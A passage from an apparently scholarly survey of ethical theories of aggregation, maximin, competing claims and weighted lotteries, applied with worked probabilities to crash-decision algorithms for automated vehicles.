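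Leben's book avoids this result by measuring changes instead of final amounts. The program then compares a loss of 15 with a loss of 1 and hits the second person. But "worst-off" now means the person who loses most, who may still be better off than everyone else. Being already ill or in danger no longer gives someone priority, which makes protecting the worst-off less appealing.

### Maximin with limits

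On an ordinary trip, a car that cared only about the lowest survival chance would stay parked. Leben's design avoids this with a potential field, a map that assigns a push or pull to every position. The destination attracts the car, and each obstacle repels it more strongly the higher the worst-off person's chance of death in a collision. Leben admits that a strong enough goal could overwhelm the repulsion. Maximin then no longer decides by itself, and someone has to set how much arriving counts against danger. (The Munich planner uses maximin differently, as one of several principles in its cost function.)

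The original position can also support a less extreme rule. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) adopts Harsanyi's framework but uses recent decision theory to defend relative prioritarianism, which she calls an intermediate position. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* describes this view as a form of utilitarianism that weights people's interests by their rank in the distribution. The view gives the most weight to the interests of the worst-off and some weight to everyone else's.

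A simple version, with invented weights, shows how this works. Order the people under each option by their chance of death. Give the person at greatest risk a weight of 1, the next a weight of *r*, then *r*², and so on. With *r* = 1 this is the plain total, and with *r* = 0 it is maximin. In the six-person case, hitting the barrier scores 0.03 whatever *r* is, while going straight scores

0.02 × (1 + r + r² + r³)

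At *r* = 0.5, going straight scores 0.0375, so the car hits the barrier. At *r* = 0.25, it scores about 0.027, and the car goes straight. The choice changes when *r* is about 0.34, so the car goes straight only if each person counts for at most about a third as much as the person ranked just above them in danger.

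## Comparing people's claims instead of adding their losses

With any fixed rank weight below 1, adding more people soon barely changes a group's score. At *r* = 0.5, a group of people who each face a 0.02 chance of death scores less than 0.04, no matter how large it is. A program using that weight would expose a million people to that risk, killing about 20,000 of them, to spare one person a 0.05 chance of death. The plain total has the opposite fault, since enough headaches can outweigh a death. Many philosophers want the number of people to matter when the harms are comparable, but not when one side's harms are trivial next to the other's. They start with what each person could demand for herself, then ask which people's demands may be combined.

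### Justifying a principle to each person

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) is the usual starting point. In Scanlon's view, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject every principle that would permit it. To judge whether a rejection is reasonable, he compares objections one person at a time. Each objection must concern what the principle would do to the person objecting, such as harming her or treating her unfairly. Nobody may object on behalf of a group, or because an outcome contains more total suffering.

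In Scanlon's best-known example, equipment in a television station's transmitter room has fallen on Jones's arm and is giving him painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes. If they wait an hour for the match to finish, his injury will not get worse, but the shocks will continue. If the viewers' annoyance added up, a large enough audience would justify leaving him there. Scanlon thinks the rescuers must free Jones at once, whatever the size of the audience, because no single viewer's objection to missing some football compares with Jones's objection to an hour of shocks.

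The method has a problem when the harms are equal. Suppose a rescuer can save either Ann or both Bob and Carol. Each has an equally strong objection to dying, and the method does not let Bob and Carol combine theirs. John Taurek concluded that he would toss a coin. Scanlon argues that the rescuer should save the two, but he does so without adding their claims together. If only Ann and Bob were in danger, the rescuer could save either. If Carol is also in danger and the rescuer decides exactly as before, she can complain that her presence made no difference, so he is not giving her life the same significance as the others'. He must therefore let her claim break the tie in favor of saving her and Bob.

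Henning (2023), in *Numbers without aggregation*, endorses Michael Otsuka's objection to a similar argument by Frances Kamm. A rescuer who compares people only one pair at a time finds that Ann ties with Bob and that Ann ties with Carol, and neither comparison breaks the other tie. Carol's claim breaks the tie between Ann and Bob only if the rescuer weighs it together with Bob's against Ann's, which looks like adding.

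Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, points out that Carol's complaint would also be no stronger if her side had a billion people instead of two. Most people think it should be stronger. Scanlon later wrote that he found his treatment of aggregation the least satisfactory part of the book.

The tie-breaking argument is harder to apply when the harms are unequal. Most people think that preventing enough cases of paraplegia could justify letting one person die. For the argument to give that result, several people's claims to avoid paraplegia must first combine to match one person's claim to life. But then several claims to avoid a headache might do the same. Scanlon suggested that a lesser harm counts against a greater one only if it is serious enough to be "relevant" to it, but he did not explain what makes a harm relevant.

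### Which claims may be added

Alex Voorhoeve gave an explanation in a 2014 article, *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* His view is the standard version of limited aggregation, on which lesser claims may be added together against a greater one only if they are serious enough compared with it. It works in three steps:

1. Measure the strength of each person's claim, which depends on how much they stand to lose.
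2. Set aside every claim that is too weak next to the strongest claim competing with it.
3. Add up the remaining claims and choose the option that satisfies the greatest total.

A person's claim is relevant if she would be allowed to put herself first in a choice between herself and the stranger with the stronger claim, and too weak to be relevant if she would have a duty to give way.

In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar applies this test to two cases in which Xavier will die without help. In the first, Yolanda and many others will get a headache if the rescuer saves him. Yolanda would have a duty to put up with a headache to save Xavier's life, so she can't ask the rescuer to spare her the headache instead. The same is true of the others, so the rescuer must save Xavier however many of them there are. In the second case, Yolanda and the others will lose their legs if the rescuer saves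 him. Nobody has a duty to give up her legs for a stranger's life, so these claims count, and enough of them outweigh Xavier's.

One advantage of the test is that it gives a reason for the threshold beyond people's reactions to cases. Zhang objects that it depends on facts unrelated to how serious a harm is. Suppose Yolanda once solemnly promised to save Xavier's life even if she would lose both arms. Her promise forbids her from putting her arms first, but a third party deciding between them should surely still count her arms. If thousands of people had made the same promise, the test would imply that the third party should save Xavier however many of them lost their arms.

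Road users have rarely promised one another anything, so this objection matters less for a car. A bigger problem for its designers is that the test needs a boundary somewhere between a headache and the loss of a leg. Many people would say that a stranger must accept a sprained finger to save a life. They would probably disagree about a broken arm, and few would say that she must give up a hand.

### Adding people or options

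Critics have constructed cases in which limited aggregation gives inconsistent answers. They use three harms, such as death, losing a leg and losing a finger, and assume that a leg is relevant to a life and a finger is relevant to a leg, but a finger is not relevant to a life.

Patrick Tomlin's case starts with a choice between saving one person from death and saving ten people from losing a leg. Suppose the ten should be saved, but one more relevant claim on the other side would reverse the result. One person who will lose a finger then joins the first group, and a million such people join the second. On Voorhoeve's view, the million don't count because they compete with someone who will die, but the one does count because the strongest claim against hers is that of someone who will lose a leg. The rescuer must therefore switch to the first group, even though almost all the newcomers joined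 the second.

Adding or removing an option can have a similar effect. In an example from Lazar, a rescuer can save one person from death, a larger group from losing a leg, a still larger group from losing a finger, or a huge group from headaches. When the life is at stake, fingers and headaches don't count, and the rescuer should save the legs if there are enough of them. If she can't save the life, the fingers start to count and can outweigh the legs. John Halstead concluded that a rescuer choosing among the last three groups ought to pay to find out whether she could also save the life, even though she knows she wouldn't save it.

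Lazar avoids this result by letting outweighing carry over from one comparison to the next. If a life far outweighs a finger, and a group's legs together outweigh the life, then those legs also far outweigh the finger. The rescuer should therefore save the legs whether or not they could save the life instead. But some rankings in his version still reverse when the options change. For example, the ranking of legs and headaches depends on whether the rescuer could save a group of fingers instead. Lazar defends this by arguing that choices express respect or disrespect for the people they affect, including those the rescuer doesn't help. That defence seems weak for a car's software, which has no attitude to anyone. It could apply only to the designers, and they chose the rule without knowing who would be on the road.

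Joe Horton's *Always Aggregate* (2018) argues that no version of limited aggregation can escape. His case has two stages.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | One death | One million fingers |
| Stage 2 | One death and 15 legs | One million fingers and 15 legs |

Suppose that 15 legs outweigh one death and that a million fingers outweigh 15 legs. At stage 1, the rescuer must save the first group, because fingers don't count against a life. Stage 2 adds the same harm, 15 legs, to both groups, so it seems she should still save the first group. But she can match the groups part by part. The second group's 15 legs outweigh the first group's death, and its million fingers outweigh the first group's 15 legs. On that reasoning, she should save the second group.

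A rule that always adds people's losses avoids the conflict, since it favours the second group at both stages. Horton thinks we should accept such a rule. The drawback is that we must then also accept, as Norcross did, that enough headaches outweigh a life.

### Counting votes

Henning gives a different argument for saving the greater number. In his main example, one castaway is starving on one island and two on another, and a lifeboat can reach only one island. Each castaway has a claim to rescue, and Henning argues that each also has a claim to a say in the decision. He compares this to surgery, where a patient's need gives a doctor a reason to operate, but the patient decides, even if she decides badly. Likewise, if all three castaways radioed the lifeboat's captain to ask for a coin toss, he ought to toss a coin, even if he thought they were making a tragic mistake.

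The captain can't save everyone, but he can give everyone an equal share of influence. A theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952 shows how. For a choice between two options, majority rule is the only method that meets four conditions:

- It always gives a definite result, which may be a tie.
- It treats all voters alike.
- It treats both options alike.
- If the group is tied or already leans towards an option, and one voter moves in that option's favour, the option wins.

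If each castaway votes for the captain to come to her island, the two on the second island outvote the one on the first. On Henning's account, the captain goes to the second island because he owes each castaway an equal vote, and he doesn't have to add up the value of their lives.

When the captain can't ask, Henning wants him to act on his best estimate of how the castaways would vote. Suppose a friend's house is on fire and firefighters can save either her diary or her stamp collection. Someone who knows she would choose the stamps should tell the firefighters to save those, even if he thinks she would be better off with the diary. Without other evidence, the captain may assume that people would vote to save themselves.

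For unequal harms, Henning tentatively proposes weighted votes. People with more at stake get more voting power, and people with trivial stakes get no vote. The person with the most at stake always has a vote, and so does anyone whose stake is close to that of someone who already has one. In Horton's case, the people who might lose a finger have no vote at stage 1, because losing a finger is too far from losing a life. At stage 2, the people who might lose a leg get votes, and so do those who might lose a finger, because losing a finger is close enough to losing a leg. Henning sees no paradox in the changed result, because a different electorate reached it and two electorates need not agree.

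He accepts that a rescuer who follows these votes could have cyclical preferences, choosing to save legs over a life, fingers over legs, and the life over fingers. Somebody who controlled the order of the choices could charge her for each switch. A person acting for one electorate after another might have to accept this, but it is harder to accept in a car that revises its plan several times a second as people come in and out of view.

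Henning limits his argument to rescues and doesn't extend it to actively harming one person to help others. The castaways all have an interest in reaching some decision, because everyone starves if the captain does nothing. But a cyclist whom the car will hit only if it swerves has no reason to agree to a vote on whether it should. The argument therefore fits the allocation of donated organs better than it fits crashes. Henning mentions waiting lists that admit patients who need several organs, although those organs could save several other people. He sees nothing wrong with this if the people affected helped to set the rules democratically.

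### Equal consideration

Zhang stays closer to Scanlon. He first explains why headaches don't count against a life. If someone folds up a Rembrandt to steady a wobbly table, the wobble gives her no reason at all to destroy the painting, so her mistake is more than underestimating its worth. Similarly, Zhang argues, a headache is normally a reason to help someone, but it is no reason to let another person die. Since this is true of each headache, a million people with headaches have no such reasons to combine.

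His second argument explains why the rescuer should save Bob and Carol instead of Ann. A rescuer who saves Ann lets two people die for her sake. To save Bob, the rescuer would have to let only Ann die, since Carol is saved on the same trip. If Ann's life is important enough to justify letting two others die, Bob's equally important life is an even stronger reason to let one die. Bob can therefore complain, on his own behalf, that the rescuer values his life less than Ann's. Carol can say the same. If they were part of a group of a million, the rescuer would be giving up a million lives for Ann but not one for Bob, and Bob's complaint would be much stronger. Scanlon's tie-break could not explain why the complaint grows with the size of the group.

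In cases of paraplegia, Zhang requires that what a rescuer gives up for each person be roughly proportional to what that person has at stake. Letting a vast number of people become paralysed to save one life would violate that requirement.

The argument assumes that two deaths are a greater loss than one, which Taurek denied. Zhang accepts that losses can add up in this sense, but holds that the total matters only as background to an individual's complaint. Zhang argues that the rescuer shouldn't simply choose the smaller total loss, because that would bring back the headache problem and leave no particular person who could say that the rescuer had wronged her.

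Zhang deals with Tomlin's and Horton's cases by letting weaker claims cancel one another even where they can't count against a life. The rescuer leaves out any claim that can't affect, directly or through other claims, whether the strongest claim prevails, then works upwards from the weakest claims that remain. In Tomlin's case, one of the million fingers cancels the single finger on the other side, and the rest drop out. The ten legs still outweigh the one death, so adding the fingers doesn't change the result. In the second stage of Horton's case, the million fingers cancel the first group's 15 legs. That leaves the first group's one death against the second group's 15 legs, and the second group wins.

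This handles Tomlin's case well. In Horton's, adding equal groups of people to both sides still reverses the choice. Zhang thinks the reversal is justified because the finger group's claims can count against those of the new people, whose legs are at stake. The procedure is definite enough to program, but a planner using it could change course because equal numbers of people appeared on both sides of the road.

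### Does a small chance of death give a small claim?

In all these cases, the rescuer knows who will suffer what. A planning program has only probabilities, and philosophers disagree about what claim a chance of death gives someone. On the ex ante reading, a person's claim depends on her own prospects before the outcome is known, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of death gives her a small claim. On the ex post reading, whoever will die has a claim against death, even if nobody can yet name that person. That claim still gets less weight in the final total if it is uncertain whether anyone will die.

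Johann Frick defended the ex ante reading in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) with an example about two vaccines. A virus will kill a million children if nobody acts. The first vaccine would save all of them but permanently paralyse one of each child's legs. The second would give each child a 999-in-1,000 chance of surviving unharmed and a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. The second might well be the better bet for every child. About 1,000 children would die if they all got it, but on the ex ante reading none would have a decisive complaint, because each faced only a small risk in return for a large benefit. If doctors knew in advance which 1,000 children the second vaccine would fail, those children could object that it offered them nothing, and Frick thinks choosing it would then be wrong.

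Marc Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argued against this kind of reasoning in *Decide As You Would with Full Information!* (2013). In the simplest case, exactly 1,000 children would die from the second vaccine. If Frick is right about known victims, an official who learned the children's names would choose the first vaccine, whatever the names were. She therefore already knows what she would choose with full information, and it seems odd to do the opposite just because she lacks the names. A defender of Frick can reply that knowing the names would change what she could justify to each family, because without them every family has reason to want the second vaccine.

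Lazar thinks neither reading works on its own. He objects to the ex ante reading with a case in which a rescuer can spare either one person a 1/2 chance of death or each member of a large group a 1/10,000,000 chance. Each group member's claim is too weak to count against the first person's, so the rescuer would have to help the one person even if the group had 100 million members, ten of whom would be expected to die. Frick would avoid this result by treating justifiability to each person as one consideration that overall well-being can outweigh. But Lazar, following Horton, replies that enough headaches would then outweigh a life again.

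Everyday risks are a problem for the ex post reading. A single drive to buy popcorn is acceptable because it is so unlikely to kill anyone. But if enough people make such trips, somebody will almost certainly die, and on the ex post reading that person's claim against death makes everyone's claims to popcorn irrelevant. A government setting one policy for all the trips would have to forbid them. Lazar suggests that defenders of this reading might judge a series of acts by whether each act is permissible, but he thinks this is a stretch.

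Multiplying the strength of each claim by its probability doesn't work either. In one of Lazar's examples, Xavier has a 0.99 chance of dying without treatment, and a billion other people each have a 0.1 chance of a headache. Either all of them get a headache or none do. Saving Xavier's life is worth 1,000,000 and curing a headache is worth 1, but headaches count only if Xavier isn't ill. Treating Xavier is then worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. The chance that he is well and the others have headaches is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so treating them is worth 0.001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000,000. Averaging across the possibilities therefore favors treating the headaches, even though Xavier will almost certainly die without treatment and the rule puts his claim first in every case where he is ill.

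Lazar himself proposes comparing each person's risk with the harm that others can expect, by considering how much risk that person would have a duty to accept to prevent that harm. He gives the example of two terrorist attacks, each of which would kill 100 people on average. One exposes more people to a smaller risk, but this hardly seems to affect how much danger a bystander should accept to stop it. By contrast, nobody has to accept a 0.9 chance of death to prevent headaches, however many there are. But Lazar finds it plausible that someone would have to accept a 1/10,000 chance of death to prevent nine million headaches.

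In Lazar's first version, a person at high risk could still have the decisive claim even when many more deaths were likely on the other side. He therefore added a rule that a set of claims gives way whenever the relevant expected harms on the other side are greater. If one person has a 1/2 chance of death and ten million others each have a 1/1,000,000 chance, the rescuer should help the ten million, because she can expect to prevent ten deaths instead of half a death.

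When the harms are comparable in this way, the revised rule leads to the same choice as minimising total expected harm. The two differ only when one side's harms are minor next to the other's. Many emergency choices between road users involve death or serious injury on both sides, so Lazar's rule would not change them. It would mainly affect how a planner weighed bruises, jolts and delays against a life.

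### Straight or swerve

If we leave the barrier aside for now, the car in the six-person case can either go straight towards the pedestrians or swerve towards the cyclist. Each pedestrian has a 0.12 chance of death or serious injury if the car goes straight, and the cyclist has a 0.20 chance if it swerves. On the ex ante reading, these chances are the strengths of their claims when harm means MAIS3+.

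If the pedestrians' claims are relevant, the program adds them and gets 0.48, which is more than the cyclist's 0.20, so the car swerves. If they are irrelevant, the program considers only the cyclist's claim and the car goes straight. It would go straight even if there were 400 pedestrians, of whom 48 would be expected to die or suffer serious injury.

Voorhoeve's test suggests that the claims are relevant, because a pedestrian would hardly have a duty to accept a 0.12 chance of serious harm to spare a stranger a 0.20 chance. But a program needs a numerical threshold for relevance, and the measure of harm affects whether a claim meets it. Suppose a claim counts if it is at least half as strong as the strongest claim competing with it.

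| Measure of harm | Each pedestrian | Cyclist | Pedestrian's claim as a share of the cyclist's | Four pedestrians together | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIS3+ | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.48 | Swerve |
| Serious injury counts as 0.105 of a death | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.28 | 0.122 | Straight |
| Deaths only | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 | Straight |

In the second row, the pedestrians would win if their claims counted, but each claim is too weak to qualify. At that weight, the plain total favours swerving over going straight. In the third row, the cyclist wins either way.

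Bringing back the barrier shows the trouble with extra options, which can change how the program compares the existing ones. Hitting the barrier would give the passenger a 0.53 chance of death or serious injury. With MAIS3+ as the measure, neither a pedestrian's 0.12 nor the cyclist's 0.20 is half of that, so only the passenger's claim counts. Going straight and swerving both satisfy that claim because both avoid the barrier. The method therefore gives the program no reason to prefer swerving, although it did when the car couldn't reach the barrier.

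On the ex post reading, the threshold applies to the harms themselves. Going straight leads to 0.08 expected deaths and 0.40 expected serious injuries, and swerving leads to 0.10 of each. If serious injuries count against a death, the pedestrians' side is stronger whenever an injury is worth more than about 0.067 of a death, and the car swerves. If designers think broken ribs are too slight to count against a death, only the deaths count, and the car goes straight.

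### Ethical Valence Theory

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planning method called Ethical Valence Theory on the idea of competing claims. The method, inspired by Voorhoeve and Scanlon, does not add different people's claims together. It applies only in a dilemma, when every available action would break at least one of three duties: to keep passengers safe, to keep other road users safe, and to obey traffic law. Otherwise an ordinary planner drives the car.

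Every road user has a claim to safety, which is stronger the more a collision would hurt them. As in the companion paper by de Moura and colleagues, harm is a road user's speed change multiplied by a vulnerability factor. Here the factor equals 1 / (1 − P), where P is the probability of a MAIS3+ injury at that speed change, so a P of 0.5 doubles the harm score. The program then averages the harm over the places where the car might end up. In the simulations, a manoeuvre usually had a 0.8 chance of working as planned, a 0.1 chance of going slightly too far left and a 0.1 chance of going slightly too far right.

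A collision counts as severe if the speed change exceeds a fixed threshold, usually the one that gives about a 10% chance of a MAIS3+ injury. The threshold is 6.94 metres per second for a pedestrian, 7.78 for a frontal collision between vehicles, and 5.56 for an impact on the driver's side.

Each road user also has a valence, a rank for how acceptable the public would find it to protect them. In the example ranking, young pedestrians come first, followed by old pedestrians, young passengers, old passengers, other adult pedestrians and other adult passengers. The researchers based this ranking on surveys in which people in Western countries preferred to spare the young and the vulnerable. They acknowledge that Germany's ethics commission on automated driving forbids distinctions by age. Without those distinctions, the ranking would have little more than categories such as cyclist and pedestrian.

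A moral profile, which the designers choose, settles conflicts between the passengers and everyone else:

- **Risk-averse altruism** protects the road user with the highest valence, as long as the risk to the car's own passengers is not severe.
- **Threshold egoism** protects the car's own passengers, as long as the risk to road users with a higher valence is not severe.

In one simulation, an automated car carrying a young person and two adults could hit an oncoming car, a young pedestrian or a wall. The pedestrian had the highest valence and the automated car's occupants had the lowest.

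| Speed before the dilemma | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 54 km/h | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 27 km/h | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At 54 km/h, all three collisions were severe, so the "altruistic" profile switched to protecting the passengers and ran over the pedestrian. The passengers' expected harm was 2.46 if the car hit the pedestrian and 12.64 if it hit the wall. The "egoistic" profile switched the other way and sacrificed the passengers. At 27 km/h, hitting the pedestrian or the wall fell below the limits, so the altruistic profile protected the pedestrian and the egoistic profile protected the passengers.

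The switch is abrupt because the program never weighs the two sides' claims against each other. At 54 km/h, hitting the pedestrian would have caused her a harm of 15.7, and hitting the wall would have caused the passengers almost the same harm, 15.8. Yet under either profile, one side gets all the protection. The researchers admit this is an extreme way to settle the conflict and that countless compromises are possible. Their simulation covers one scene at two speeds, with every road user's position known exactly. It shows that the method can run and what it would choose in that scene, but gives no evidence that the public would accept those choices.

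Under either profile, the program ranks a vehicle or group of several people by how many of them have a high valence, and otherwise ignores the number of claims. The companion paper by de Moura and colleagues uses three policies instead of valences and profiles. One, based on Rawls, starts from the option that spreads expected harm most equally and reduces the largest harm without increasing anyone else's. A utilitarian policy minimises the sum of expected harms, and an egalitarian one gives extra weight to harms that are unevenly spread.

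In the six-person case, every possible collision carries a chance of a MAIS3+ injury far above the 10% that the researchers usually treat as severe. If pedestrians and cyclists rank above passengers, the egoistic car hits the barrier. The altruistic car goes straight or swerves, since either choice leaves its passenger unhurt.

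## Drawing lots, with or without weights

Leben's algorithm chooses at random only when options tie. Some philosophers would also draw lots when one option would kill more people than another, so that everyone in danger, even a person alone on one side, has some chance of survival.

### Taurek's coin

*Should the Numbers Count?* (Taurek 1977) began the debate with an example in which six people will die without a drug that is in short supply. One of them, David, needs all of it, while the other five need only a fifth each. Most people would give the drug to the five, but Taurek denied that their number is a reason to do so.

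Taurek considered what each person stands to lose. David and the five others would each lose their own life, but nobody would suffer five deaths. Letting the five die is worse for them, while saving them is worse for David, and Taurek saw no further point of view from which either outcome is worse overall. David would do nothing wrong by preferring his own survival, and Taurek thought a stranger could take David's side too. Saunders (2009), in *A Defence of Weighted Lotteries in Life Saving Cases*, interprets Taurek as saying that the rescuer may save whomever she likes, but that tossing a coin would be fair because it gives all six the same chance. A coin toss leads to three deaths on average, compared with one if she saves the five.

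Saunders notes that the step from David to the stranger is open to question, because David has a special reason to care about his own life and a stranger doesn't share that reason.

Scanlon and Kamm objected that tossing a coin gives no weight to anyone who joins a group that already has a member. Adams (2020), in *The Disrespectfulness of Weighted Survival Lotteries*, points out that saving the greater number can also give people no weight. A rescuer who must choose between three people and one saves the three, and she still does so if a second person joins the one, so the newcomer makes no difference. Scanlon could reply that the newcomer would have mattered if the numbers had been different. But Saunders answers that a defender of the coin can say the same about a newcomer to the larger group, who would have mattered if no one else had been in it.

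Other writers give weight to both fairness and numbers. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, holds that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that the rescuer should still save the five because the greater good outweighs fairness. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, also holds that we can care about both numbers and equal chances.

### Giving larger groups better odds

Kamm described a compromise called the procedure of proportional chances, in which each group's chance of rescue matches its share of the people in danger. Under this procedure, David has a 1/6 chance and the five have a 5/6 chance, so the expected number of deaths is about 1.67.

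Every additional person now changes the odds. A group of two competing with one person has a 2/3 chance of winning, and a third member raises this to 3/4. If someone then joins the person on the other side, the larger group's chance falls to 3/5.

*The individualist lottery* (Timmermann 2004) reaches the same odds without giving chances to groups. The rescuer draws one name, with an equal chance for each person, and saves the winner and anyone who can be saved at the same time. David has a one-in-six chance of winning. *Spinning the Wheel or Tossing a Coin?* (Huseby 2011) argues that people who reject consequentialism should still toss a coin.

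Iwao Hirose asked why the draw should pick someone to save rather than someone to abandon. Suppose a rescuer can save either Ann or both Bob and Carol. If she draws one of the three names to decide whom to abandon, Bob and Carol both die if either is drawn. The larger group then has a 2/3 chance of dying, compared with 1/3 for Ann.

Saunders avoids this result by drawing losers one at a time. If Ann's name comes out first, the rescuer saves Bob and Carol. If Bob's name comes out first, the rescuer draws again between Ann and Carol. If Carol survives that draw, the rescuer goes to her and might as well save Bob too, since this doesn't make Ann worse off. Overall, Ann has a 1/3 chance and the others have 2/3, as in the proportional lottery.

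### Scharding's four algorithms

Scharding (2020), in *Recognize Everyone's Interests*, applies weighted lots to automated vehicles. She considers dilemmas in which every option costs at least one life, and compares four algorithms:

- **Kill fewer people** chooses the option with the fewest deaths.
- **Protect passengers** puts the people in the car first.
- **Equal concern for survival** gives everyone an equal chance, as Taurek's coin does.
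- **Recognize everyone's interests** draws lots with odds that depend on how many people each option would spare.

Scharding defends the last of these. In her example, a car must kill either its one passenger, one pedestrian to the side, or four pedestrians ahead. Each of the six people has a 1/6 share in the decision. Each person survives under two of the three options, so the algorithm splits their share evenly between those two.

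| Whose share | Kill the passenger | Kill the pedestrian to the side | Kill the four ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger (1/6) | 0 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Pedestrian to the side (1/6) | 1/12 | 0 | 1/12 |
| Four pedestrians (4/6) | 4/12 | 4/12 | 0 |
| Chance of the option | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/6 |

The expected number of deaths is (5/12 × 1) + (5/12 × 1) + (1/6 × 4) = 1.5. The next table compares this figure with two of the other algorithms, assuming that a car minimising deaths tosses a coin between the two options that each kill one person.

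| Algorithm | Passenger's chance of survival | Side pedestrian's chance | Chance for each of the four | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill fewer people | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal concern for survival | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Recognize everyone's interests | 7/12 | 7/12 | 5/6 | 1.5 |

Protecting passengers guarantees the passenger's survival, but the program would need another rule to decide which pedestrians die.

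When shares are split evenly, half of the passenger's share goes to killing one pedestrian and half to killing four. That part of the lottery works like Taurek's coin toss. Oddly, the chances would be the same if there were one pedestrian in place of the four.

One way of extending Saunders's procedure to three parties avoids this. The program crosses off names at random until one party has no names left, and that party dies. The four pedestrians die only if theirs are the first four names crossed off, which has a 1/15 chance. Expected deaths fall to 1.2, and the passenger and the side pedestrian each have an 8/15 chance of survival. Walden, in *Aid That Leaves Something to Chance*, observes that someone can devise a procedure to produce any set of odds. A defender of Scharding's odds therefore has to explain why an even split, which leads to more deaths on average, is fairer than crossing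 off names.

### Respect and large numbers

Scharding bases her argument on what she calls the new trolley problem, which is to explain the intuition that it is wrong to kill a smaller group to spare a larger one solely because fewer people would die.

She answers that doing so disrespects the humanity of the people in the smaller group. The language comes from Kant, who used "humanity" for the capacity to reason and set one's own goals, and held that it gives each person a dignity that has no equivalent. Under Scharding's algorithm, everyone's interest in survival affects the odds, and nobody is certain to die merely for being outnumbered. She adds that the algorithm will probably kill fewer people anyway. In her example, the chance that only one person dies is five in six.

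One objection is that the lottery could kill 50,000 people to spare one. If each group's chance of being spared is proportional to its size, this would happen only once in 50,001 draws on average.

The average cost is also smaller than the example suggests. If a proportional lottery decides between groups of *n* and *m* people, the expected number of deaths is

[n/(n + m)] · m + [m/(n + m)] · n = 2nm/(n + m)

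This is always less than twice the size of the smaller group. With 50,000 people against one, it is just under two deaths.

These figures show that the lottery would rarely end in disaster, but not that a car should kill 50,000 people if the draw came out that way. Saunders discusses a similar case with a million people and replies that giving the smaller group a chance is the point of a lottery. He also allows that someone who thinks more deaths are worse can let the greater good override fairness. A designer who took that view would need to set a number above which the car skips the lottery and decides by numbers alone, a practice Scharding calls disrespectful.

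Adams argues that weighted lotteries can themselves fail to respect people equally. In his example, John sees one swimmer stranded on one rock and two on another, and can reach only one rock in time. He holds a lottery that gives the first rock a 1/3 chance and the second a 2/3 chance, and the first rock is chosen. On the way he notices a third person on the second rock, so he holds another lottery, with chances of 1/4 and 3/4, and the second rock is chosen. Then he notices one more person on each rock, so there are now two people on the first and four on the second.

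The correct odds are now 1/3 and 2/3 again, as in his first lottery. If only proportional odds matter, John should respect the result of that lottery and swim back to the first rock. But the only change since he turned towards the second rock is that each side has gained one person. Adams argues that if the two newcomers matter equally, their arrival might justify a new lottery but can't directly reverse what John should do.

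Timmermann's version avoids the objection because it requires a new draw whenever someone new appears, to give that person a chance of winning. That would be awkward for a car, which could change direction each time it noticed another pedestrian. A programmer might instead have the car pick one random number between 0 and 1 at the start and keep it, choosing the first group whenever the number is below that group's share. But this brings back Adams's problem. In his example, a number between 1/4 and 1/3, which would come up one time in twelve, would send John to the first rock, then the second, then back to the first.

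Scharding's proposal seems to have attracted little published discussion. In 2024, the philosophy index PhilPapers listed no works citing the article, although such lists are often incomplete. The objections above come from the older debate about rescues, in which the rescuer fails to save people but doesn't kill them.

### Whether traffic is already a lottery

Scanlon rejected weighted lotteries because he saw no reason to "reshuffle the moral deck". Saunders takes this to mean that chance has often already decided who is in the larger group. Suppose five people are on a ship that breaks up in a storm, and luck puts four of them in a lifeboat and leaves one in the water. If rescuers always save the larger group, each person has a 0.8 chance of survival before the storm. With a weighted lottery, this falls to

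0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

All five would therefore reject the lottery in advance. The same reasoning applies to Scharding's example if each of the six people is equally likely to be in any position. Everyone then has a 0.83 chance of survival if the car kills the fewest people, but only 0.75 with her lottery.

Saunders then changes the example so that David is a fisherman who always sails alone and the other four are tourists who always sail together. David never had a chance of being in the larger group. He can reasonably complain about a policy of always saving the larger group, unless that policy also covers fires, medical care and other emergencies in which he is as likely as anyone else to be in the majority.

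Road users fall between the sailors and the fisherman. Most people sometimes walk, sometimes drive and sometimes share a bus, so chance already gives them much of what a lottery would. A woman who cycles to work alone every day is more like the fisherman. A lottery would give her a chance of being saved, which she never gets if cars always save the larger group. But a car can't tell her apart from someone who cycles once a year, so it would have to hold the lottery in every such dilemma, and more people would die overall.

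Lotteries also make most sense when what's at stake can't be divided. Saunders discusses Hirose's example of two hungry people and two loaves of bread, where giving each person a loaf is fairer than tossing a coin to decide who gets both. A car passing between two cyclists can often divide the spare room between them instead of drawing lots.

### Lots in the six-person case

The groups in the six-person case are the same sizes as those in Scharding's example, so her algorithm would give the same probabilities of 1/6 for going straight and 5/12 each for hitting the barrier and swerving. But Scharding designed it for dilemmas in which someone is certain to die. It counts the people in each group but doesn't account for how likely they are to be hurt, so the car would swerve towards the cyclist five times in twelve even if the barrier could only bruise the passenger.

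With the probabilities in the table, the expected number of deaths is

(1/6 × 0.08) + (5/12 × 0.03) + (5/12 × 0.10) = 0.0675

If the car always hit the barrier, the passenger would face a 0.03 chance of death. The lottery gives the cyclist a 0.042 chance, so the person in most danger is worse off with the lottery.

A designer could repair the algorithm by basing each person's share on their chance of death. The chances would then be 0.31 for going straight, 0.43 for the barrier and 0.26 for swerving. Expected deaths would fall only slightly, to 0.064, because each share is split evenly between two options, so no option can get more than half of the total. Even if the barrier were harmless, the car would still drive at somebody half the time.

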